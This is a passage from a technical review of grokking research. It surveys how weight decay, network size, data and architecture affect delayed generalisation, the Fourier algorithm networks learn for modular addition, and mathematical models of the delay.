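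Kataria conjectures that there is a critical strength of weight decay, near 1, below which the network stays at the memorising solution. The experiment does not establish this, because many networks with weaker weight decay generalised, and others might have done so after 150,000 steps. The division network of Power and colleagues needed about a million steps to generalise without weight decay.

### Depth, architecture and activation

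Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, compared several types of network on addition modulo 97, training on 20% of the table. They measured the delay between 99% training accuracy and 99% test accuracy. Weight decay had the clearest effect. These are the results for ordinary networks with four hidden layers, trained with SGD, with three runs at each setting:

| Weight decay | Runs that generalised | Average delay (steps) |
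|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0 of 3 | None within 400,000 |
| 0.00005 | 1 of 3 | 388,000 |
| 0.0001 | 3 of 3 | 220,000 |
| 0.0005 | 3 of 3 | 45,333 |
| 0.001 | 3 of 3 | 25,333 |
| 0.002 | 0 of 3 | Did not fit the training set |

For weight decay between 0.0001 and 0.001, the delay between memorisation and generalisation was close to inversely proportional to weight decay. Doubling weight decay once more prevented the network from fitting even the training set.

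This upper limit casts doubt on Manir and Rupa's conclusion that deeper networks need stabilising components (residual connections and layer normalisation). They report that two-layer networks usually generalised, four-layer networks never did, and eight-layer networks with these components generalised in three of five runs. But the four-layer networks in that comparison used weight decay of 0.002 and never fitted the training set. Wider four-layer networks with weight decay of 0.0005 and a higher learning rate generalised in all five runs without any stabilising components. The four-layer networks' failure therefore probably came from the training settings rather than from depth.

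Which activation function did better also depended on the settings. With strong weight decay, networks with GELU units (a smoothed version of ReLU) generalised in none of five runs, and those with ReLU units in two of five. In wider networks with weaker weight decay and a higher learning rate, both types always generalised, and the delay was 45,600 steps for GELU and 196,800 for ReLU.

Transformers and ordinary networks differed less. In the first comparison, the transformer's average delay was 1.11 times as long as the ordinary network's. After Manir and Rupa chose the best weight decay for each, it was 1.90 times as long, at 50,800 steps against 26,800. There is too little evidence to attribute this gap to architecture, because the standard deviation among the five transformer runs was 38,745 steps and the two architectures used different optimisers.

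### How large a network must be

Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, found that delayed generalisation begins at network sizes larger than the size needed to memorise the training set. They trained two-layer transformers of many sizes on half of the table for modular division. From experiments with random labels, they estimated that these transformers can store about 0.785 bits per weight. For $p = 97$, the training set has 4,656 examples with about 6.6 bits each, so about 39,000 weights should be enough to memorise it. On the tables they tested, some transformers with more weights than they needed for memorisation generalised without delay.

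Song and Ye explain this as a race between memorisation and generalisation. For each size of transformer, they measured how many epochs it took to memorise random labels with as much information as the division data, and how many it took to generalise on division itself. Small transformers generalised faster than they memorised. Both times fell as the transformers grew, but memorisation time fell more, so at some size memorisation became faster. Across ten primes from 97 to 139, the size at which the two times crossed had a rank correlation of 0.988 with the size at which every run began to show a delay. The delay typically began at a size about 32% smaller than predicted. However, the measured generalisation time may include some memorisation, so the two times may not be fully separate.

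They then fitted formulas to both times and extrapolated to larger primes, predicting that no size of transformer would consistently generalise late above a prime of about 168 (uncertainty range 149 to 193). At 193, 197 and 199, none of the sizes they tested showed a delay in all ten runs, but there were five exceptions at 173, 181 and 191. The broad trend agrees with Power and colleagues' finding that larger training sets remove the delay, since half of a larger table contains more examples.

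Song and Ye found a much stronger effect of network size than Kataria did. Kataria's networks ranged from about 100,000 to 960,000 weights, and the power law predicts that the largest will generalise about 1.5 times as fast as the smallest. Song and Ye's formula gives a factor of about 12 for the same increase. Song and Ye used transformers, many of them much smaller than Kataria's networks, so neither estimate can safely be applied to other architectures.

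### When more data slows learning

In modular arithmetic, the delay depends less on the number of examples than these results suggest. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* describes a test that kept the modulus at 31 and enlarged the training set in two ways, only one of which added new arithmetic to learn. The delay differed by at most about a third from the value predicted for that modulus, whereas a prediction based on the number of examples was wrong by a factor of two to four.

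More data can even slow learning down. In *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization*, Lee and No (2026) trained transformers to align pairs of short DNA sequences by filling in a table of 36 scores, each calculated from neighbouring entries. The transformers reached high test accuracy in the fewest steps with a training set of intermediate size. With larger sets, the delay between memorisation and generalisation nearly disappeared, but training and test accuracy both took longer to rise. In three-digit multiplication, by contrast, extra data first helped and then made little difference.

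So and colleagues looked for the cause in cellular automata, rows of cells that are each 0 or 1 and change according to their own value and those of their two neighbours. In Rule 90, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its neighbours is 1. This is a parity of two bits, so in random rows neither neighbour alone gives any information about the result. But a small random sample always has accidental imbalances that make single cells slightly informative. Single cells become less informative as the sample grows, and they propose that this is why learning slows.

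To test this, they trained transformers on rows in which 13 to 15 of the 20 cells were 1. If 14 are 1, a cell whose left neighbour is 1 becomes 0 about 68% of the time, and a cell whose left neighbour is 0 becomes 1 about 74% of the time. In such rows the left neighbour alone is a useful clue, much like the lower terms of a staircase function. With large training sets, transformers trained on these rows learned the rule in far fewer steps, even though they were still tested on ordinary random rows.

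In a second test, So and colleagues removed the accidental clues from the first update of a 2,000-example training set, and the transformers took longer on average to fit it. Removing the clues also changed other statistics of the data, so the clues may not be the only cause. So and colleagues also have not measured such clues in the DNA task, where the slowdown first appeared.

### Outside neural networks

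Delayed generalisation can also occur in other kinds of model, so its causes can't all be specific to neural networks. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, produced it in linear regression, though only with a carefully chosen setup. The model was trained on only two examples to predict whether a number $x$ was positive, using four inputs: $x$, $x^2$, $x^3$ and $\sin(100x)$. Its initial weights were 0.0005 on $x$, the useful input, and 0.9 on each of the others.

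The model soon classified both training examples correctly, but its accuracy on new examples caught up only after about 2,000 epochs, as the weights on the three distracting inputs shrank. Without a penalty on large weights, it had not generalised after a million epochs. As in the earlier regression example, gradient descent alone never changes the part of the initial weights that the training data leave unconstrained, so only the penalty can shrink that part. *To Grok Grokking* (2026) proves bounds on the length of the delay in ridge regression, which is linear regression with this kind of penalty.

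Miller and colleagues also found delayed generalisation in Gaussian processes. These models predict similar outputs for similar inputs, and training adjusts how much each input feature counts towards similarity. One task was to find the parity of three bits hidden among 37 irrelevant features. The model gradually learned to ignore the irrelevant features and generalised late. When Miller and colleagues removed the part of the training objective that penalises complexity, they no longer saw delayed generalisation.

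Irrelevant inputs also lengthen the delay in neural networks. Miller and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer on six operations modulo 7, adding up to 40 random bits to each example. The delay grew roughly exponentially with the number of added bits (the correlation between the number of bits and the logarithm of the delay was 0.92). They suggest that extra inputs create many more ways to memorise the training set but hardly any new ways to generalise.

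Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in non-neural models*, went further and removed gradient descent altogether. They used a kernel machine, which makes predictions by comparing a new input with the training examples. An ordinary kernel machine has a fixed measure of similarity, but theirs improved it by repeating three steps:

1. Solve directly for the kernel machine that fits every training example exactly.
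2. Calculate which combinations of inputs most affect its predictions.
3. Give those combinations more weight in the measure of similarity, and start again.

The second step uses the matrix

$$G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(x_i)\,J(x_i)^\top$$

where $J(x_i)$ contains the derivative of every output with respect to every input at training example $x_i$. The third step uses the square root of $G$ to weight the inputs. The method calculates derivatives, but it never uses them to reduce the loss step by step.

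On arithmetic modulo 61, training accuracy was 100% and training loss was zero from the first round. Test accuracy stayed near zero for about eight rounds and then rose quickly to 100%. Test loss was also flat at first, even when computed only on the output for the correct answer, so the sudden rise did not come merely from measuring accuracy instead of loss. Throughout this time, the matrix of input weights steadily approached its final pattern.

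That pattern was enough to make the task easy. When Mallinar and colleagues gave an ordinary kernel machine inputs transformed by a random matrix of the same general form, it generalised without learning any features. Neural networks trained on 17.5% of the table with the transformed inputs reached 100% test accuracy within several hundred epochs and with little delay, while those given the original inputs had not reached it after 3,000.

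These experiments show that delayed generalisation does not always require gradient descent, falling training loss or shrinking network weights. Mallinar and colleagues also argue that it does not always require a switch from fixed features to feature learning, because the features in their kernel machine improved from the start. But their results do not show what causes the delay in neural networks, since different models could generalise late for different reasons. Even among the models that are not neural networks, those of Miller and colleagues needed a penalty on complexity, while the kernel machine had no explicit penalty.

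## What networks compute before and after they generalise

Test accuracy shows when a network generalises, but not how. To try to work out what a trained network computes, researchers can inspect every weight and record the output of every unit. They test their explanation with ablations, which remove part of the computation. If the explanation is right, removing the essential parts should greatly reduce accuracy, and removing everything else should have little effect. Modular addition suits this method because researchers can check a network on every possible input.

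### The Fourier algorithm for modular addition

In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) reverse-engineered a one-layer transformer that had learned addition modulo 113 from 30% of the addition table. They found that it adds numbers by adding angles.

Numbers can be added modulo $p$ by spacing 0 to $p-1$ evenly around a circle and adding their angles. With $p = 7$, neighbouring numbers are 51.4° apart, so 5 sits at 257.1° and 4 at 205.7°. The two angles add up to 462.9°, which is one full turn plus 102.9°. This is the position of 2, which is the remainder when 5 + 4 is divided by 7.

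The network uses several circles at once. On the circle with frequency $k$, each number is $k$ times as far round as on the basic circle, so $a$ sits at angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/p$. The computation has four steps:

1. The embedding, a table of learned values for each input symbol, converts $a$ and $b$ into the sines and cosines of $w_k a$ and $w_k b$.
2. The attention and hidden layers combine these into the cosine and sine of the summed angle, $w_k(a+b)$. With $\alpha = w_k a$ and $\beta = w_k b$, the identities they use are:

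$$\cos(\alpha + \beta) = \cos\alpha\,\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\,\sin\beta$$

$$\sin(\alpha + \beta) = \sin\alpha\,\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\,\sin\beta$$

3. For each possible answer $c$, the output layer computes

$$\cos(w_k(a+b-c)) = \cos(w_k(a+b))\cos(w_k c) + \sin(w_k(a+b))\sin(w_k c)$$

4. It adds these cosines over the frequencies, each with its own weight, to get the logit for $c$.

At the right answer every cosine equals 1. At wrong answers the cosines differ between frequencies and partly cancel. For $5 + 4 \bmod 7$, with all three possible frequencies weighted equally, the logits are:

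| Answer $c$ | $k=1$ | $k=2$ | $k=3$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| **2** | **1** | **1** | **1** | **3** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

A single frequency is enough to rank the right answer first, but only by a small margin when the modulus is large. Modulo 113, the right answer would score 1 and the closest wrong answer 0.998. The network that Nanda and colleagues analysed used five of the 56 possible frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If these had equal weights, the right answer would score 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answer about 2.6.

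Two measurements support this reading. A weighted sum of $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$ over the five key frequencies explained 95% of the variance in the network's 1.4 million logits. For 433 of the 512 hidden units, a simple formula in a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variance in the unit's output.

Ablations supported the same conclusion. Removing any key frequency from the logits raised the loss substantially, while removing any other frequency did not. When Nanda and colleagues removed everything except the key frequencies, the loss fell by 70%. They also tested the hidden layer, where the algorithm needs only ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each key frequency. Keeping only those ten halved the loss, while removing them raised it from 0.00000024 to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from giving every answer equal probability.

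### Three phases of training

Nanda and colleagues then used the key frequencies to look back at earlier stages of training. They defined two progress measures, quantities that change smoothly before a sudden change in accuracy:

- Restricted loss is the loss when only the key-frequency terms (and a constant) remain in the logits. It is low if the generalising circuit works well by itself.
- Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples after removing only the key frequencies. It is low if the network can still answer those examples from memory.

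Together with the ordinary losses, these divide training into three phases:

| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Falls | High | Falls | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Low | High | Rises | Starts to fall |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Low | Drops suddenly | Levels off | Keeps falling |

Test accuracy jumped during cleanup, after the generalising circuit had formed. Until then, the memorising part of the network distorted the logits on new pairs. The sum of squared weights fell smoothly during circuit formation and sharply during cleanup, so Nanda and colleagues think weight decay drives both phases. This evidence is a correlation within training runs, but their networks also did not generalise without some form of regularisation.

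The last two phases are less distinct than their names suggest, because restricted loss kept falling during cleanup, so the circuit was still improving. Both measures also depend on frequencies that researchers learn only by analysing the trained network. Researchers can use them to explain a jump afterwards, but Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they can't use them to predict when one will happen. A single well-understood network is enough to refute the idea that nothing useful happens during a plateau, but not to establish how many other tasks or larger networks follow the same three phases.

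Other networks also contain parts of the algorithm before they can generalise. Swaroop (*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, 2026) trained ReLU networks with one hidden layer on addition modulo 97. Their input weights formed near-perfect square waves rather than smooth sine waves. When 30% of the training labels were wrong, the networks scored only 0.40% on new pairs. Swaroop measured each unit's main frequency and its phases (how far its waves are shifted), then replaced the learned weights with ideal waves that matched them, which raised accuracy to 95.8%. The same procedure recovered substantial accuracy from networks that had only just memorised their training data. But the procedure supplies the correct wave shapes and gives every unit equal strength, so the original networks contained only parts of a working algorithm.

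### Hidden progress on sparse parity

A long plateau followed by a jump could also come from a random search that eventually hits on a solution. The runs by Nanda and colleagues already count against this, since every step used the whole training set and nothing was random after the initial weights. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, tested the idea directly on sparse parity, mostly with fresh examples at every step. Four observations contradicted it:

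- The training time of roughly $n^{O(k)}$ steps, described earlier, is far shorter than a random search over weights would need, because random weights come close to a solution with a probability that shrinks exponentially in $n$.
- In a million runs, none succeeded unusually early. A random search is most likely to succeed on its first try.
- Runs with the same initial weights but different random batches took similar times.
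- For larger $n$, training time grew faster than the original power law, which would not happen with an exhaustive random search.

The first gradient already differs between the bits that determine the label and the rest. For example, suppose the input is five bits, each $+1$ or $-1$, and the label $y$ is the product of the first two. One ReLU unit starts with all its weights at 1 and trains on the loss $-y\hat{y}$, where $\hat{y}$ is its output. Averaged over all 32 inputs, the first step raises the weights on the two relevant bits and lowers the other three by a third as much. With $n$ bits, $k$ of them relevant, this difference shrinks like $n^{-(k-1)/2}$ as $n$ grows, so detecting it takes many examples. SGD amplifies it gradually while accuracy stays at chance.

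Barak and colleagues saw this progress in the largest change in any weight since the start of training. Their proof for ordinary ReLU networks needs special initial weights and very large batches, but their experiments worked under much broader conditions. When they reused a small training set and added weight decay, the networks first memorised the set and generalised later.

### Sparse and dense subnetworks

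In *A Tale of Two Circuits*, Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023) looked for the hidden units responsible for each stage. They trained networks with 1,000 hidden units to compute the parity of three bits out of 40, using 1,000 examples. At regular intervals during training, they measured how many of the units with the largest weights were needed to reproduce all the network's predictions.

While the network was memorising, it needed a large share of its units. After it generalised, it needed only six units in three runs and eight in the other two. The weights of these few units grew rapidly just before test accuracy jumped, while those of most other units shrank. Delayed generalisation can therefore involve growth in a small part of a network even when weight decay is shrinking the rest.

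The earlier, dense subnetwork may do more than memorise. When Merrill and colleagues trained transformers on modular addition, test accuracy before the jump was above chance and matched the share of test pairs whose reverse was in the training set. A network trained on $3 + 8$ can apparently answer $8 + 3$. In modular division, where order matters, test accuracy stayed near zero.

### Generalising without forgetting

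A network can generalise without losing what it memorised. *To Grok or Not to Grok* (Doshi, Das and colleagues, 2023) trained networks on half of the table for addition modulo 97, with 35% of the training labels replaced by random ones. Without any regularisation, the networks reached nearly 100% accuracy on the test set and on the training set, including its wrong labels.

Doshi and colleagues scored each hidden unit by how strongly its weights concentrated on a few frequencies, and found two distinct groups. Removing low-scoring units reduced accuracy on the wrong labels but left test accuracy high. Removing high-scoring units did the reverse, so largely separate units encoded the rule and the wrong labels.

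With strong weight decay, nearly all units became periodic. Test accuracy was then about 100%, but training accuracy settled near 65% because the networks gave the true answers for the mislabelled examples. Dropout had a similar effect. Batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's signal, left the memorising units in place but reduced their influence on the output.

These results qualify the account of cleanup, because they show that a network can generalise while still memorising, provided the memorisation has too little influence on new inputs to change the answers. One proposed explanation for why weight decay favours the periodic units is that they produce equally large logits with smaller weights.

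### How each unit settles on a frequency

*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that knowing sines and cosines can solve modular addition does not explain why training finds them. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation based on competition within each hidden unit.

A unit's random initial weights are a mixture of all possible frequencies. While the weights are small, each frequency grows almost independently of the others. A frequency grows faster if it starts with a larger amplitude and if its phases in the input and output weights are better aligned. Growth also speeds up as the amplitude increases, so a frequency with a small early lead comes to dominate the unit. He et al. prove this for gradient flow with units that square their input, and their experiments with ReLU networks show the same single-frequency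 pattern.

Each unit then gives a noisy answer, and the noise mostly cancels when many units with different phases add their outputs. Some noise remains even in an ideal network of this kind, whose logits have false peaks at $2a$ and $2b$. For $5 + 4 \bmod 7$, the logits are proportional to 2.5 for the right answer, 0.75 for the answers 3 and 1, and −1 for all others.

In a run with delayed generalisation, He and colleagues found that the network first memorised with a distorted version of this solution. It then generalised in two stages, with weight decay removing the weaker frequencies. The weight norm was still growing in the first stage, whereas in Nanda and colleagues' run it fell throughout circuit formation. A shrinking total norm is therefore not a reliable sign that a network is starting to generalise.

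### Other groups and other algorithms

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) extended the Fourier algorithm to other operations, including composing rearrangements of five objects (the group $S_5$). They proposed that the network represents each element by a matrix, with matrix multiplication corresponding to combining elements. It multiplies the matrices for $a$ and $b$ by the inverse of the matrix for $c$ and adds up the diagonal entries of the result. This sum is largest when $c$ is the right answer. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the sum is $2\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$.

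Two sets of matrices explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits of their main $S_5$ network, and training went through the same three phases. Ablations supported this interpretation for seven groups of operations and two architectures. However, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) reports that *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) later overturned it for rearrangements. The 2023 paper found that networks trained in the same way instead use cosets, which are equal-sized blocks of related elements. In addition modulo 6, for example, the blocks $\{0, 3\}$, $\{1, 4\}$ and $\{2, 5\}$ are cosets. Two different algorithms may need the same signals, so ablations that identify those signals may not show which algorithm a network uses.

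Modular addition itself may have more than one solution. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, call the algorithm of Nanda and colleagues the "clock" and describe another, the "pizza", which uses the midpoint between the positions of $a$ and $b$ on the circle. The direction of the midpoint from the centre indicates the sum. If $a$ and $b$ are on opposite sides, the midpoint falls at the centre and indicates nothing. On a 12-hour circle this happens for both $1 + 7$ and $2 + 8$, although the answers differ. The pizza's logits therefore contain an extra factor:

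$$\left|\cos\left(\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

In a transformer whose attention was fixed and uniform, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the logits from each circle, compared with 75% for the clock formula. One circle alone gave 32.8% accuracy and three gave 91.4%, so combining circles compensated for the weaknesses of each. The clock algorithm requires multiplication, which attention can provide, while the pizza algorithm needs only absolute values, which ReLU units can compute. As Zhong and colleagues gradually restored normal attention, networks switched from the pizza algorithm to the clock algorithm.

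Many networks fitted neither description well. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that solved the task passed a strict test for circular embeddings, compared with 6% to 12% of deeper ones. The others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues did not analyse in detail.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, dispute that the clock and the pizza are different algorithms. They found that the signals entering the hidden units formed the same flat disc for each frequency in both the original clock and pizza networks, as expected if the network adds the two positions. They conclude that the clock does not occur in practice. However, the logits of the two original networks depended on $a - b$ to very different degrees, so the networks probably differ in their later steps. *Grokking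 Can Be Steered* (2026) used the same logit measure on networks trained with several learning rules, and all the networks scored at the clock end of the scale.

McCracken and colleagues argue that all these variants follow one abstract algorithm, modelled on the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem implies, for example, that a number from 0 to 14 that leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3 and remainder 4 when divided by 5 must be 14. Each remainder narrows the answer to a coset, and only one number belongs to both cosets. A network does this approximately. Each frequency narrows the answer to numbers that are close together on its circle, and several frequencies together single out one. This also works for prime moduli, which have no exact cosets to use.

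The number of frequencies needed grows only logarithmically with the modulus. By their theorem, eight random frequencies are enough modulo 113 to give at least a 50% chance that the right answer beats every wrong one by 30% of its own score. Modulo a million, 21 are enough. The number of frequencies in trained networks also grew roughly logarithmically. Because the unified description covers both the clock and pizza algorithms, it doesn't specify how a given network carries out each step.

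### In what sense the learned algorithm is simple

The Fourier algorithm is simple by several measures. Nanda and colleagues' network needed only ten directions to produce 113 logits, so the map from its hidden layer to its output had low rank. A few frequencies and weights also take less space to describe than about 3,800 memorised answers. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) notes that many studies find that the learned vectors for the numbers lie close to a circle in two dimensions, whereas a standard theory of classifiers predicts $p - 1$ dimensions.

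How slowly the solution changes with its input is a poor measure of its simplicity here, because the network receives the numbers as arbitrary symbols with no order. The key frequencies ran from 14 to 52, out of a maximum of 56, so the solution is not simple by that measure. But renumbering the inputs can turn any one frequency modulo 113 into the lowest.

Training does not always find the simplest solution. One frequency would be enough for modular addition, and four hidden units can compute the parity of three bits, though the networks of Merrill and colleagues used six or eight. The number of frequencies a network learns also depends on its architecture. McCracken and colleagues report that networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding learn about half as many frequencies as the modulus, and that adding an embedding or another layer sharply reduces the number.

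Chughtai and colleagues expected networks trained on $S_5$ to learn the smallest matrices that could solve the task. Across 50 runs, smaller matrices were more common, but networks often learned larger ones too. They also learned one set of four-by-four matrices more often than another, even though the less common set performs better for a given weight norm.

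## Mathematical models of the delay

In several simplified models, researchers can calculate when a network will generalise, or at least what its delay depends on. The cause of the delay differs between models. In some, the network is slow to learn new features, and in others its weights are slow to shrink. Some linear models also generalise late, even though they have no features to learn.

### From fixed features to learned ones

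In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) propose that a network memorises in the kernel regime, where its features hardly change, and generalises later, when it starts to learn features. They multiply the network's output by a constant $m$ to control how long the first stage lasts.

Suppose the network computes $m\,g(\theta)$, its error on an example is $e$, and the learning rate is $\eta/m^2$. With squared loss, one step changes the weights by an amount proportional to $(\eta/m)\,e\,\nabla g$, which changes the output by an amount proportional to $\eta\,e\,\|\nabla g\|^2$. The change in output doesn't depend on $m$, so a network with $m = 100$ fits its training data about as fast as one with $m = 1$, while its weights move only a hundredth as far.

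The main task has $D$ random inputs, and the target is the square of one weighted sum of them. A network that keeps its initial features fixed needs a number of examples proportional to $D^2$ to learn this target, while a network that learns features can do it with a number proportional to $D$. For $D = 100$, ignoring constants, that is 10,000 examples versus 100. With a training set between these sizes, the network can fit the training data using its initial features but must learn better ones to generalise. With much more data, training and test loss fall together.

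Kumar and colleagues trained a two-layer network on this task by plain gradient descent, without weight decay. The test loss rose at first because the initial features favour linear functions of the inputs, and the target has no linear part. After 1,000 to 2,000 epochs the hidden weights began to line up with the relevant combination of inputs, and the test loss fell. Raising $m$ lengthened the delay, and a small enough $m$ removed it.

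The delay also depends on how well the initial features suit the task. Kumar and colleagues showed this by using eigenvectors of the initial kernel as training labels, ranked from easiest to hardest for the kernel to learn. The network generalised immediately on the first eigenvector, late on the 70th and never on the 100th.

This account explains why other researchers had linked long delays to large initial weights, which also keep a network in the kernel regime. Kumar and colleagues removed the delay by lowering $m$ without changing the initial weights, both on handwritten digits and in the one-layer transformer of Nanda and colleagues. *Position* (2025) similarly argues that the ratio of the initial weights to the target matters, so enlarging the target values works as well as shrinking the weights. Kumar and colleagues do not derive a formula for the length of the delay or for the amount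 of data required.

Yuandong Tian's 2026 theory of feature emergence divides delayed generalisation into three stages. First, the output layer fits the training labels using random hidden features. Weight decay then helps the gradient reaching the hidden layer carry information about the labels, and each hidden unit independently learns a feature by climbing an energy function whose peaks are the possible features. In the last stage, the units interact, and the gradient directs them towards features that are still missing. The middle stage resembles He and colleagues' account of how each unit settles on one frequency in modular addition. Weight decay has a larger role in Tian's theory than in Kumar and colleagues' model, which does not need it.

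### When the switch is sharp

*Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (Lyu, Jin and colleagues, 2023) proves when the kernel regime ends in networks with weight decay. The result applies to gradient flow in networks that are smooth and, as in Lyu and Li's margin theorem, homogeneous. The initial weights are a fixed vector multiplied by a large number $\alpha$, the initial output is zero, and the weight decay $\lambda$ is small. The initial features must be able to fit the training set.

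Take any small positive number $c$. As $\alpha$ goes to infinity, the theorem gives two results:

- At time $(1-c)\frac{\ln \alpha}{\lambda}$, the network computes the kernel solution. In classification, this is the widest-margin classifier on the initial features, and in regression it is the smallest-norm fit.
- At some time between $\frac{\ln \alpha}{\lambda}$ and $(1+c)\frac{\ln \alpha}{\lambda}$, the network comes close to meeting the first-order conditions for the widest margin, or the smallest norm, among all settings of its own weights.

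Since $c$ can be as small as we like, the switch takes up a vanishing share of the total time as $\alpha$ grows.

The logarithm comes from weight decay. During the first phase, the weights shrink to about $\alpha e^{-\lambda t}$ times the fixed vector but keep almost the same direction. While they are large, a tiny turn in their direction changes the output enough to fit the training data. At $t = (\ln \alpha)/\lambda$ they have shrunk to about the size of the fixed vector, and a tiny turn is no longer enough, so the features have to change. With $\lambda = 0.001$, the weights reach this size after 2,303 units of time for $\alpha = 10$ and 4,605 for $\alpha = 100$, where time is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. Increasing $\alpha$ from 10 to 100 therefore doubles the time. Halving the weight decay also doubles it.

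In one test, Lyu and colleagues trained a matrix factorisation on 5% of the entries of a 97-by-97 multiplication table. The table has rank one, so a few entries determine the rest, but the kernel solution fills every missing entry with zero. Training fitted the known entries in about ten steps, but the test loss dropped sharply only after about a million. With $\alpha = 10$, a learning rate of 0.1 and weight decay of 0.0001, the formula gives about 230,000 steps, roughly a quarter of the observed number. This gap is not surprising, because the theorem is about the limit of very large $\alpha$.

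The later solution generalises better only if it suits the data. Lyu and colleagues also built a classification task that suits the earlier kernel solution, and observed an effect they call "misgrokking". Test accuracy reached 100% early, then fell to nearly 50% after much longer training, although the network still fitted its training set.

Weight decay also affects how suddenly a network generalises. Lyu and colleagues report that a two-layer ReLU network trained on modular addition without weight decay eventually generalised perfectly, but without a sharp transition. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) similarly describes a network that quickly reaches the kernel solution, then moves slowly through solutions that fit the training data perfectly towards one with learned features. Weight decay can start or speed up this slower phase.

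### How long weights take to shrink

A simpler model asks only how long weight decay needs to shrink the weights. If the gradient of the loss is zero, each step multiplies the weight norm by $1 - \eta\lambda$. Starting from norm $R_1$, the norm after $n$ steps is

$$R_1(1 - \eta\lambda)^n \approx R_1 e^{-\eta\lambda n}$$

Setting this equal to $R_2$ and solving for $n$ gives

$$n \approx \frac{\ln(R_1/R_2)}{\eta\lambda}$$

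With a learning rate of 0.001 and weight decay of 1, the norm halves in $\ln 2/0.001 \approx 693$ steps and falls to a tenth in about 2,303.

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, propose that the delay is proportional to this time, with $R_1$ the norm at memorisation and $R_2$ the norm after generalisation. Their proof assumes that the loss gradient vanishes wherever the network fits its training data. They tested the law on one-layer transformers trained with AdamW on half of the table for modular addition, using the learning rate and weight decay above. The third and fourth columns below allow a comparison with shrinking by decay alone:

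| Modulus | Norm at memorisation → after generalisation | Steps needed by decay alone | Measured delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53 | 73 → 14 | 1,680 | 2,086 |
| 97 | 66 → 18 | 1,320 | 950 |
| 127 | 57 → 21 | 1,010 | 585 |

The predicted delays have the right order of magnitude and are shorter when the norm has less to shrink. Across 49 runs with seven moduli, predicted and measured delays had a correlation of 0.91. In another test, Truong and colleagues predicted the delay in 60 runs from norms and an estimated rate of shrinking. The average error was 35%, and 57 of the predictions were too long.

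The transformer of Nanda and colleagues had the same learning rate and weight decay but trained on only 30% of its table, and it generalised after a much longer delay, roughly 10,000 steps after memorising. In that time, weight decay alone would have divided the norm by about 22,000. If the norm fell to a quarter, it shrank at a net rate of $\ln 4/10{,}000 \approx 0.00014$ per step, so the gradient must have cancelled about 86% of the decay.

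Cross-entropy loss can produce this resistance. Smaller weights give smaller logits, which raise the loss, so the loss gradient pushes the weight norm up. Once this push nearly balances weight decay, the norm can fall only as fast as the network finds ways to produce the same logits with smaller weights. The formula does not account for the time this takes.

The runs by Truong and colleagues also show some sign of this resistance. They fitted an exponential curve to the squared norm and found a rate of about 0.0014 per step. They compared this with $\eta\lambda = 0.001$ and concluded that AdamW speeds up the shrinking. But a squared norm shrinks twice as fast as the norm, so decay alone would give 0.002. The lower fitted rate suggests that the gradient slowed the shrinking.

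Two of their other results also fit the law badly. Cutting the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.0001 should make the delay ten times as long if the norms stay the same, but the average time to generalise became 57 times as long, and one of the five runs never generalised. Under the law, the norm must be larger at memorisation than after generalisation. With weight decay of 2, three of ten runs generalised after an average of nearly 44,000 steps, although their average squared norm was 599 at memorisation and 602 after generalisation.

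Shrinking the weights also cannot be the whole mechanism in a homogeneous network. As Lyu and colleagues point out, multiplying all the weights of such a network by the same positive number leaves every predicted class unchanged. To generalise, the network must change the direction of its weights, and weight decay alone does not do that.

### Escape with random batches

Random batches make training noisy, so the time to leave a memorising solution varies between runs. Luo, Gagné and colleagues (2026), in *A Stochastic-Geometric Theory of Scaling Laws in Grokking*, model training with Adam as a random process and calculate the average time. In their picture, the initial weights lie on a thin outer shell around the origin. The memorising solutions form another shell inside it, and the generalising solutions form a core at the centre. The average number of steps from the memorising shell to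 the core is approximately

$$\frac{s}{\eta\lambda}\ln\frac{R_M}{R_G} + \frac{c_1}{b\lambda} + \frac{c_2}{\lambda^2}$$

where $R_M$ and $R_G$ are the norms at which training first reaches the two kinds of solution, $b$ is the batch size, and $s$, $c_1$ and $c_2$ depend on the task and weakly on the batch size.

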